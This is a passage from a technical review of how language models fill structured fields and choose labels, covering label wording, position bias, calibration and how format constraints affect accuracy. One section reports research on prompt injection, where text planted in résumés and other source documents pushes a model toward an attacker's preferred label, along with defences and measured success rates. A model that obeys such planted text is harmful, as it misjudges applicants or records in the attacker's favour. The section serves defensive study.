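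Models can choose a catch-all label such as "other" even when a more specific label fits. Murin also asked two models to choose reasons for admission from 47 labels. Catch-all labels made up 44.1 per cent of GPT-5.4 nano's choices and 26.4 per cent of the larger GPT-5.4's choices on the same notes. Murin had no reference answers, but the larger model used specific labels such as "trauma_fracture" more often, so many of the smaller model's catch-all choices were probably unnecessary.

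### Blank fields in real documents

Models do better on real documents than the artificial tests might suggest, though they still invent values. On handwritten medical forms, *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) found that most models recognised at least 85 per cent of empty fields. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised 93 per cent and filled in the other 7 per cent.

Published rates of invented values depend heavily on the denominator. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* reports a median of 2.63 per cent, or 1 in 38, because the model extracted 38 attributes for each sensor. But a model can invent a value only for an attribute that the source paper omits. If a paper omits 8 of the 38 and the model invents one of those, the rate is 2.63 per cent of all attributes but 12.5 per cent of the missing ones. The second figure measures how often a registry's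 model fills a gap that it should leave empty.

Models also sometimes leave a field blank when an answer exists. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, two models extracted nothing for three variables that had values in the reference data. Two of the variables required clinical judgement, and the third, family history of cancer, could be scattered across several notes. A researcher who saw only the blanks might conclude that the hospital had never recorded the information.

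*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts omitted values separately from invented ones, a difference that a single score can hide. Another benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), gives a correct null the same credit as a correct value. This rewards models for leaving blank fields blank, but a program that always returned null would score 80 per cent on a form with 80 per cent of its fields empty.

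## What sways the choice among valid labels

Even when the label set contains the right answer, a model's choice can depend on the labels' wording and order and on the field names. Text in the source document can also push the model towards a particular label. The output is valid in every case, so a validity check won't catch a wrong answer.

### Label wording

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, measured the effect of wording by naming the same 18 labels in ten ways. The labels were scenarios, such as weather or alarms, and each of 1,000 short requests in Russian belonged to one of them. The model, Ru-Jev, is a small classifier with 307 million parameters that doesn't generate text. It scores each label separately against the request, so the order of the labels can't affect its answer. It chose either from all 18 labels or from five, the right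 one and four others.

Beskorovainyi compared two releases of the model. The newer one had seen more wordings of many labels in training, including English words spelled in Cyrillic letters. The table shows the accuracy of each release for six of the ten vocabularies, in per cent:

| Wording of the labels | Older, 5 labels | Newer, 5 labels | Older, 18 labels | Newer, 18 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
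| Ordinary Russian words | 95.6 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Department names | 83.5 | 86.9 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| English-derived jargon | 63.3 | 85.5 | 43.1 | 64.0 |
| Office slang | 64.8 | 78.0 | 42.8 | 47.6 |
| Three-letter abbreviations | 40.3 | 37.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Letter codes | 26.5 | 27.0 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| *Guessing* | 20.0 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

On the same requests with 18 labels, the newer release's accuracy fell from 89.2 to 47.6 per cent when the labels were slang instead of ordinary words. The ordinary words were in both releases' training data, which explains some of the drop.

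Training on varied wordings helped most with jargon, where accuracy rose by more than 20 points. This was a favourable case, because Beskorovainyi had added the Cyrillic spellings to raise that score, and the jargon labels are English words in Cyrillic. The gain on slang with 18 labels was too small to distinguish from chance.

The extra wordings didn't usefully improve results on abbreviations or codes. On the nine codes that didn't resemble anything in the training data, the newer release scored 6.1 per cent with 18 labels, barely better than guessing. An arbitrary code has no meaning that a model could match to the request. The two releases also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra wordings.

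Opaque codes cause trouble for other models too. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options and returns probabilities but no text. The paper lists very large or opaque label sets among the reasons Jev did worse than specialised classifiers on some tasks.

A generative model can learn what a code means from the prompt. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B five examples of each label. Compared with using numbers as labels, its accuracy was 6.5 points higher with neutral identifiers and only 1.3 points higher with ordinary names.

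Written definitions may not guide a model's choice reliably if the label's name contradicts them. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested Laya, another small model that chooses among options. Its accuracy was 84.9 per cent when names and definitions agreed, 13.6 per cent when they conflicted, and 80.7 per cent with definitions alone. A registry would create such a conflict if it kept the label "benign" but defined it to include borderline tumours.

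Even single letters carry some meaning. *SALSA* (2025) asked a language model whether one sentence followed from another and tried different letters as labels. Accuracy was lowest when "N" stood for yes and "Y" for no, although the difference mostly disappeared after training on the task. Cancer registries often store tumour behaviour as a digit, with 0 for benign and 3 for malignant, but a developer can let the model choose between the words and have code convert them to digits.

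### Preferences for particular labels

A model can favour a label before it is given the document. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) documented this in GPT-3. On a test with equal numbers of texts from 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to favour labels that are common words on the web, and it also favoured labels that appeared often, or last, among the examples in the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative, although only half of them were.

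To correct for such preferences, Zhao and colleagues replaced the document with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for label $i$ given the real document, and $p_i^0$ its probability given "N/A". The corrected probability is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i / p_i^0}{\sum_j p_j / p_j^0}.$$

With one prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8 per cent positive and 38.2 per cent negative. If it then rates a review as 60 per cent positive and 40 per cent negative, dividing by the "N/A" ratings gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. This correction raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

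A truly neutral input is hard to find. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question are replaced with "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards yes. In a registry with the label "not_stated", that label is the right answer for a blank report. The correction would treat the model's preference for it as a bias and make the model less likely to abstain.

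Label length also affects the choice. The method described earlier for short label sets scores every label by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so longer labels tend to score lower. Taking the $n$th root of the product for a label of $n$ tokens removes this penalty, but favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict, such as "Business & Finance". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) therefore takes the root first and then divides by the model's preference, as in the formula above.

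On eight datasets, their method raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 63.5 per cent. Dividing without taking the root lowered the average to 15.4, because it overcorrected in favour of long labels. But on the two datasets with four and five labels, the full method scored 4 to 6 points lower than the uncorrected probabilities. Most registry fields have similarly few labels, so a developer should test the correction before using it.

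A registry that already has some correctly labelled documents can use them to estimate a model's preference for some labels over others. The newer release of Ru-Jev called 318 of 1,000 news headlines political when only 166 were. Beskorovainyi fitted one adjustment per label on half of the headlines and tested it on the other half, which raised accuracy from 56.8 to 64.0 per cent. The adjustments also depend on the mix of categories in the sample, so a registry would have to fit them again if its labels or its patients changed.

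### Position in the list

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of position bias. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answered "A" under all four orders of the options. Its answer was therefore heat, electrical, solar or light energy, depending on which came first.

Newer models show this position bias less often. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, with the right answer placed first in all of them, then second, and so on. When models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but made no difference to GPT-5.2.

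Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, though the trend has exceptions. With direct answers, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points, compared with 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. The gaps were often larger in other languages, and GPT-5.2's gap reached 20.8 points in Chinese.

These gaps may not reflect every change in individual answers, because a model could be equally accurate with every order but get different questions right. Wang and colleagues counted the changes directly by having ten leading models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 ("very negative") to 5 ("very positive"). They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive", and converted the answers back to the original scale. The share of ratings that changed ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 19.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. Some of these changes may reflect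 the unusual meaning of the numbers more than their order.

Random variation can also change answers. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the same prompt gave different answers for 0 to 16 per cent of sentences, depending on the model. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more answers than repeating the prompt did. The position of the examples sometimes had a much larger effect than the scale. When the team placed some or all of the examples after the sentence to be rated, 61.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings changed in at least one arrangement.

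On easier tasks with named labels, order may hardly matter. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the labels in three small tests of gemma4-31b, an open language model, and the model's answers changed on 0 to 2.4 per cent of items. Laya's answers changed on up to 31.7 per cent. Gemma4-31b was at least 96 per cent accurate on all three tests, which leaves little room for changes. A study by Tamba, summarised in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), found that position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60 and 95 per cent.

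Correcting the probabilities doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues applied the "N/A" correction to Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that changed when they reversed the labels rose by 3.3 percentage points. PriDe, a method that estimates the model's preference for each option letter or number, raised it by 0.7 points. Reducing the labels from five to three worked better, cutting the share by 16.3 points. A developer can also run each document with several label orders and average the results, but this multiplies the number of model runs.

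### Field names as instructions

A model writes a JSON record from left to right, so a field's name is already in the text when the model starts on its value. Token masking forces the model to write that exact name, even if the prompt used a different one. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) tested whether the name then works as an instruction.

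Seven open models with 1B to 14B parameters solved mathematics problems and returned a record with one field for the working and one for the answer. The first field was called either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le changed the name in the enforced schema, in the prompt's description of the schema, or in both. GSM8K contains school word problems, and Math500 contains harder ones. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with using "steps" in both places, in percentage points:

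| Model | GSM8K, schema only | GSM8K, schema and prompt | Math500, schema only | Math500, schema and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4.3 | −2.0 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.8 | +6.8 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +6.4 | +13.3 | −17.8 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | +2.2 | +3.6 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +6.0 | +14.3 | +0.2 | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −12.1 | +8.0 | −2.2 | +1.4 |
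| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.2 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

Changing only the name in the enforced schema changed GSM8K scores by a statistically significant amount for all seven models, from a gain of 7.81 points for Qwen2.5-7B to a loss of 12.05 points for Llama 3.2 3B. On Math500, only the two largest losses were statistically significant.

Some of the harm may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the schema. The two Llama models that lost accuracy on GSM8K gained accuracy when the prompt used the new name too, and so did the DeepSeek model on Math500. A developer can avoid mismatches by generating the prompt's description from the schema.

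Temperature can also change the direction of the effect. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gained 6.4 points from the schema change at a temperature of zero but lost 13.4 points at 0.8. Le tested only mathematics and didn't vary enum values, so we don't know whether renaming "tumour_behaviour" to "malignancy_status" would change a registry's entries.

### Instructions inside the source document

Source documents sometimes contain instructions. Some are innocent, such as a form's printed advice to tick "malignant" if in doubt. Others are planted to influence the model, which is called prompt injection. A closed label set limits the damage, because the model can't write another patient's details into an enum field, but planted text can still change which label the model chooses.

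*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends having a separate, isolated model process each untrusted document and return only a restricted answer. If the model only answers whether a file is an invoice, a malicious file can at most get itself marked as one. Similarly, a dishonest résumé can raise its own ranking but can't affect how the others are assessed. The design gives little protection when the attacker wants a particular label, as in hiring.

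Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, measured how often text planted in a résumé improved the label a model gave the applicant. The labels were "not match", "potential match" and "strong match", and an attack succeeded if it raised the résumé by at least one level. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Defensive instructions in the prompt reduced attacks by 10.1 per cent, extra training by 15.4 per cent, and the two together by 26.3 per cent. Each defence on its own also increased wrongful rejections by more than 10 per cent.

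*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports much lower rates for Jev. In each of 510 cases, Jev chose an assistant's next action from three options, one of which served the attacker. Planted text raised the probability of that option by 4.3 points on average, but Jev chose it in only 1.8 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 3.5 per cent when the researchers used Jev's reported probabilities to adapt the text. Most successful attacks occurred where Jev's leading options had been almost equally probable or where the attacker controlled most of the document.

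The models can't be compared directly because the two tasks are too different. A résumé's claims are evidence that the model is supposed to weigh, whereas the planted text in Wu and Lim's cases contained a request that conflicted with the user's.

A model that handles ordinary noise well may still follow planted instructions. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose among options about an image, found that altered inputs misled one 27B model in 3.2 per cent of cases, while planted instructions misled it in 45.7 per cent. The benchmark used other models to help select difficult cases, so neither rate applies to typical documents.

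Planted text already appears in real résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), cited by Barach (2026) in *ResumeShield*, found hidden injections in about 1 per cent of some 200,000 résumés. It distinguishes hidden commands from hidden data, such as experience that the applicant doesn't have. A filter that checks only for commands would miss the false data, which can go straight into a structured field. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model only the text that a human reader would see. Job applicants and insurance claimants may have reason to plant text, but pathologists have little reason to do so in their reports.

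### Permuting and renaming the labels

A developer can test a model's sensitivity to label order and wording without knowing any right answers. The test needs a few hundred real documents:

1. Run the same prompt twice. Any differences are random variation.
2. Rotate the labels, in both the prompt and the schema, until each label has been in every position.
3. Rename the labels with synonyms, such as "non-cancerous" and "cancerous", and convert the answers back.
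4. For each change, count the documents whose label differs from the first run, and note the direction.

A developer can make step 3 stricter by replacing the label names with neutral codes and defining each code in the prompt. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with categories of political violence to find out which ones the model recognises mainly by name.

Suppose that a registry tests 500 reports and gets these results:

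| Change | Answers changed | Benign to malignant | Malignant to benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Labels in reverse order | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Synonyms | 40 | 34 | 6 |

The order has a small effect here, perhaps 8 answers more than random variation. The synonyms have a larger effect, adding 28 tumours to the malignant total for the same reports.

The counts also give a minimum error rate. If each report has only one right label, at least one of the two answers is wrong whenever the label changes. The 40 changes therefore mean at least 40 wrong answers among the 1,000 from the two runs, an average error rate of at least 4 per cent. The true rate could be much higher, since a program that always writes "benign" would show no changes however many reports it mislabelled.

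## Whether a required format makes answers worse

A model's choice of label also depends on what it writes before the label. If a schema requires the answer straight away, the model can't work anything out first. If the schema includes a field for reasoning, the model may reason less well there than in ordinary prose. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much a required format lowers accuracy and whether token masking is the cause. In their experiments, small open models often did worse on mathematics and puzzles when they had to reason inside a format, but masking only the final answer did little or no harm.

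### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K is a set of school word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, and in Shuffled Objects it works out where things end up after a series of swaps. The models answered in ordinary text or in a requested format such as JSON, and three of them also answered in JSON mode. The requested format had one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

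The team took care to be fair to the formats. They used nine versions of each prompt, and a second model read the answer out of each reply so that small slips in form wouldn't count as errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Task | Ordinary text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
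| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Unreadable replies can't explain Llama's drop on Last Letter, because only 0.15 per cent of its JSON replies had parsing errors. They probably explain much of Claude 3 Haiku's drop on GSM8K, where it fell from 86.5 to 23.4 per cent when asked for JSON and 60 per cent of its JSON replies had parsing errors.

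On classification tasks, however, JSON mode scored higher than ordinary text in 9 of 12 comparisons, across four tasks and three models. The largest gain was in choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, where Gemini's accuracy rose from 41.6 to 84.9 per cent. Tam and colleagues suggest that a strict format helps classification by narrowing the possible answers but hinders reasoning.

In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes masking software. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts were not equivalent. One recorded JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or give the schema. No model could have determined the required output from that prompt, so the low score is poor evidence against JSON.

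Kurt then reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that stated the schema and included a worked example. On Last Letter, the model scored 73 per cent with prompt-only JSON and 77 per cent with masking. Its score rose from 77 per cent without structure to 78 per cent with it on GSM8K, and from 41 to 44 per cent on Shuffled Objects.

These results show that a better prompt can remove the large drop. They are weaker evidence for Kurt's conclusion that masking improves accuracy. Last Letter has 150 questions, so a gain of 4 points is six answers. Kurt's mask also required exactly four capital letters, which gives the model information about the answer that JSON alone doesn't. Also, .txt has a commercial interest in the result.

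Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, also found that Google's software library sorted the schema's fields alphabetically, so Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write "answer" before "reasoning". Tam and colleagues had seen the same order in every JSON-mode reply that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on Last Letter. Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution", which put the reasoning first. With this change and better prompts, masked accuracy was 93.0 per cent on GSM8K and 81.3 per cent on Last Letter, both within 1.5 points of the accuracy with ordinary text.

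The score on Shuffled Objects still fell, from 97.2 per cent in ordinary text to 86.2 per cent with masking. It was 92.3 per cent when the prompt contained the schema but no mask enforced it. Google has since released a new library that seems to fix the sorting.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared five base models, which have only learned to continue text, with six instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests. All 11 were open models with 4B to 8B parameters. The main test was SQuAD, where the model answers a question with a phrase from a passage.

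All six instruction-tuned models did worse with masked JSON than with ordinary text, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. According to the abstract, base models "often benefit" from masking, but three of the five lost between 17 and 34 points on this test. The other two improved, Llama 3 8B from 42.5 to 59.6 per cent and Mistral 7B from 64.7 to 71.5 per cent.

The scoring may have favoured ordinary text. An answer counted as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in the output, and a longer reply has more chances to include it.

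Schall and de Melo had also adapted the prompts for JSON, so this comparison changed the prompt and the mask together. In a second test, they kept the ordinary-text prompt but switched the mask on. Mistral 7B's base model then scored 4.6 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent when the prompt asked for JSON. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B lost only 2.8 points, but the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B fell from 50.6 to 17.4 per cent. A mask can therefore make answers much worse when the prompt doesn't ask for the required format.

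Scores on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a registry's enum, mostly changed less. The researchers started the model's output with `{"answer": "` and compared the probabilities of the options. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, nine of the 11 models scored within 4.2 points of their result without the JSON opening. The other two, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, lost 13 and 12 points.

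### Three causes of lost accuracy

A required format can lower accuracy in three ways, and most of the experiments above mix them:

- **Instruction.** A request for JSON changes the prompt, and the model may reason differently or more briefly even if nothing forces it to comply. A test can isolate this by comparing free text with a requested format, with no mask in either case. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did this.
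- **Mask.** To isolate the effect of blocking tokens, a test must keep the prompt the same and switch only the mask on or off. The cleanest version also keeps the reasoning the same and masks only the answer, as Nguyen and colleagues did in one set of experiments.
- **Lost reasoning.** The model must answer without working anything out if the answer field comes first or the schema has no place for reasoning. Castillo's renamed field comes closest to isolating this, because it changed the order of the fields and kept the mask.

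Much of the published evidence may reflect differences between prompts. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### The instruction and the mask

The *Format Tax* team, who also ran the retry study described earlier, tested six open models with 3B to 32B parameters on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, all with a place for reasoning before the answer. If an output didn't fit the format, the team still searched it for the answer, so a right answer counted even in the wrong form.

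On average, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of them the effect was already present without the mask. Adding examples or a written schema to the prompt didn't remove most of the loss.

The mask had a larger effect than these averages suggest in the case most like ordinary use, JSON on the mathematics test. There, requesting JSON lowered scores by 6.6 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3 3B, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points from the request and 10.9 more from the mask.

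Asking for a format probably makes answers worse partly by shortening the reasoning. The formatted output was shorter than the free text in 71 per cent of pairs, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all pairs. Answers that were right in free text were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can have less room to reason even when the schema has a reasoning field.

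Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion and attribute the worse answers to the mask. They argue that a model is likely to answer a question in prose, so it gives a token such as an opening brace very little probability. The mask forces that token anyway. After many such steps, the model is continuing text that it would rarely have produced without the mask, and it chooses worse answers.

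They tested six models on MATH500, the same mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues used. The schema asked for a list of steps and then an answer. The table combines two of their experiments and shows accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Plain prompt | JSON requested, any form counts | JSON requested, only valid output counts | JSON requested, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
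| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

If a right answer counts in any form, masking lowers the score by between 9 and 28 points. If only valid output counts, masking changes the score by between −0.4 and +3.4 points. Both comparisons use the same masked results, so whether masking makes results worse depends on whether a developer could have used the right answers given in the wrong form.

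This test doesn't fully separate the effect of the mask from the effect of lost reasoning. Without the mask, Qwen2.5 7B gave many right answers in invalid output, so it may often have reasoned in ordinary prose despite the request, and the mask prevented this. The paper's worked example mixes the two causes more clearly. The masked model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. The schema had only an answer field, so the model had no room to work out the last step.

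It is unclear why the mask made answers so much worse here than in the *Format Tax* experiments. Reddy and colleagues used older models and a list of steps instead of a single reasoning field, and either difference could matter.

Masking can also do worse than prompting when only valid output counts. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 14B scored 91.1 per cent with the JSON prompt alone and 86.4 per cent with the mask. The no-harm proof described earlier doesn't apply here, because this mask also constrained the reasoning.

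### Matched prompts and formats

Nguyen and colleagues tested the proof's predictions on eleven open models with 1.7B to 32B parameters. Ten models solved the tasks, and the largest only converted the other models' answers to the required form. Each comparison used the same prompt and required format with and without masking.

They distinguish two kinds of rule. A *format constraint* enforces the form of the output, such as a JSON object with an answer field that may hold any text. A *validity constraint* also rules out impossible answers. The answer had to be exactly four letters for Last Letter and a whole number of zero or more for GSM8K. An enum is also a validity constraint.

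With both the format and validity constraints on, masking matched or beat unmasked output in every comparison on GSM8K, Last Letter and a harder, eight-name version of Last Letter. The largest gain from validity constraints was 17.4 percentage points (reported as 17.4% in the paper). Llama 3 8B rose from 53.6 to 71.0 per cent on Last Letter, a relative gain of about a third. The format constraint alone did not change its score.

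Many of these gains come from correcting answers that don't match the model's reasoning. In one case, a model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya". The four-letter rule kept it from stopping after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". In other cases the rule only fixed the formatting, such as by changing "h e n e" to "hene", which a line of code could also do.

Strict scoring also makes some gains from the mask look larger than they are. Gemma 2 9B scored 0 per cent on GSM8K with prompt-only JSON and 86.7 per cent with the mask, but only 0.2 per cent of its unmasked replies were readable under the scoring rules. Those rules reject correct JSON if the model wraps it in Markdown code-block markers, which many programs would remove.

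In the fairest test of the mask, one model reasoned in free text and a second model converted the result to JSON, with or without a mask, so both conditions used the same reasoning. Masking raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 points across the three tasks. This is good evidence that masking a short answer doesn't lower accuracy on these tasks, but they are narrow. School arithmetic and joining letters have answers in a known format, and requiring four letters reveals more about the answer than most registry schemas can.

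### How to leave room for reasoning

Developers have three common ways to let a model reason and still get a valid record.

**A reasoning field before the answer.** The developer puts a text field first in the schema and the enum after it. For the fibroadenoma report, the model might write:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The report describes a fibroadenoma, which is benign.",
  "tumour_behaviour": "benign"
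}
```

The mask allows almost any text in the first field and only the listed labels in the second. This takes one request, and the extra field adds only a few tokens besides the reasoning. The developer should check the order of the fields in the output, because if a tool reverses them, the model chooses a label first and then writes a justification for it.

Giving the model a place to reason within the format doesn't always help. Models lost accuracy with the *Format Tax* schemas and the MATH500 schema even though these included one. On SQuAD, adding a "thinking" field lowered the scores of all 11 models that Schall and de Melo tested, and Phi-3 fell from 63.2 to 36.8 per cent. The SQuAD task is to find a phrase in a passage, which needs little reasoning. If the test's usual limit of 64 tokens still applied, a long explanation may also have left no room for the answer.

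**Free reasoning followed by a masked answer.** Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed this method in an earlier paper, *Thinking before Constraining*. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for reasoning in ordinary text and then a record in JSON.
2. The model writes with no mask until it produces a trigger token. In the later experiments, this was the token that would normally end the reply.
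3. The software switches the mask on, and the model writes the record with its own reasoning still in view.

The switch adds fewer than 15 tokens but can make a large difference for the weakest models. With masks in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 per cent on Last Letter with free reasoning but 2.0 per cent with a reasoning field. Qwen3.5 27B scored 95.7 and 93.3 per cent, respectively.

**Two-step conversion** uses two requests. The first contains the question and doesn't mention a format. The second gives the first reply to the same model, or a smaller one, to convert into a record under a mask. This roughly doubles total token use because the second request processes the first reply again.

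The table compares the three methods on GSM8K, all with masking. It counts only the tokens that the models generated, so it leaves out the text that the second request has to read:

| Method | Qwen3 8B, tokens | Qwen3 8B, accuracy | Qwen3.5 9B, tokens | Qwen3.5 9B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field | 159 | 90.9% | 184 | 91.9% |
| Free reasoning, masked answer | 188 | 91.4% | 285 | 93.9% |
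| Two-step conversion | 174 | 90.1% | 259 | 92.6% |

The choice of method hardly affects accuracy on these easy problems, but it can on harder ones. In the *Format Tax* experiments, two-step conversion significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

Reddy and colleagues also recommend two steps, first a free draft and then a masked record. On MATH500, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 43.6 to 52.8 per cent, still well below the free draft's 71.4 per cent. Extra tokens don't fully explain the gain, because when each method had 900 tokens in total, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 per cent in two steps and 28.6 per cent in one. In a test of four models on one fast processor, the second step increased running time by 13 to 46 per cent.

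The conversion can introduce new errors. In the four models for which Reddy and colleagues report this, between 16 and 27 per cent of correct drafts led to an incorrect final record. The conversion repaired a wrong draft in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. A registry that uses this method should therefore keep the draft, so that someone can tell whether an error came from the reasoning or the conversion.

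### Results for newer models

Most of these losses come from small open models, and newer commercial ones seem less affected. Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models through their providers' APIs, with extended reasoning switched off. The oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points on average when asked for a format, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Adding a mask for JSON didn't change the results much. Haiku's score was 1.6 points above its free-text result and Grok's was 4.3 points above, while GPT-5.4 nano ranged from 2.0 points below to 4.4 above, depending on the task.

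Other formats can still make answers worse. When a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points, because the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. Its training for structured output probably focused on JSON.

Current reasoning models work through a problem in separate text before the visible reply begins, so they reason before they have to write any JSON, much as in the free-reasoning method above. When Lee and colleagues turned this feature on in their six open models, average accuracy with a required format ranged from 3 points below free text to 8 points above it, depending on the model and task. Nguyen and colleagues kept the feature off throughout, so the large gaps they found between formats probably overstate the problem for a model that uses it.

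None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and four commercial models from three providers are too few to show that the problem has gone away. The tasks also differ from registry work. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction, where the model has less to work out, but they didn't test this.

The closest test to a registry field is a small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which four Qwen models labelled film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Masking the output to those two labels changed accuracy by 0.2 points for one model and not at all for the other three. The team then kept the prompt but changed the mask to allow only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The same mismatch could occur in a registry if someone renamed a label in the schema but not in the prompt.

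## How often valid records contain wrong values

Several benchmarks from 2026 score validity and correctness separately. On one with more than 5,000 records, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3 per cent of the time, but got 79.8 per cent of the values right and 46.9 per cent of the records entirely right.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

Those figures come from the Structured Output Benchmark, on which Singh and colleagues tested 21 models. Each model received a source, a question and a schema. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 documents such as reports and old scans, and 115 meetings. The team converted the documents and meetings to text first, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads images or understands speech.

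The team illustrates its scoring with a short record about the film director Hal Ashby:

| Field | Reference answer | Model's answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Hal Ashby | Hal Ashby | yes |
| `nationality` | American | United States | no |
| `is_alive` | false | false | yes |

The record is valid, its value accuracy is 2/3, and it doesn't count as a perfect record. It gets full marks on three other metrics, which measure whether the expected fields are present, whether there are extra fields, and whether each value has the right data type.

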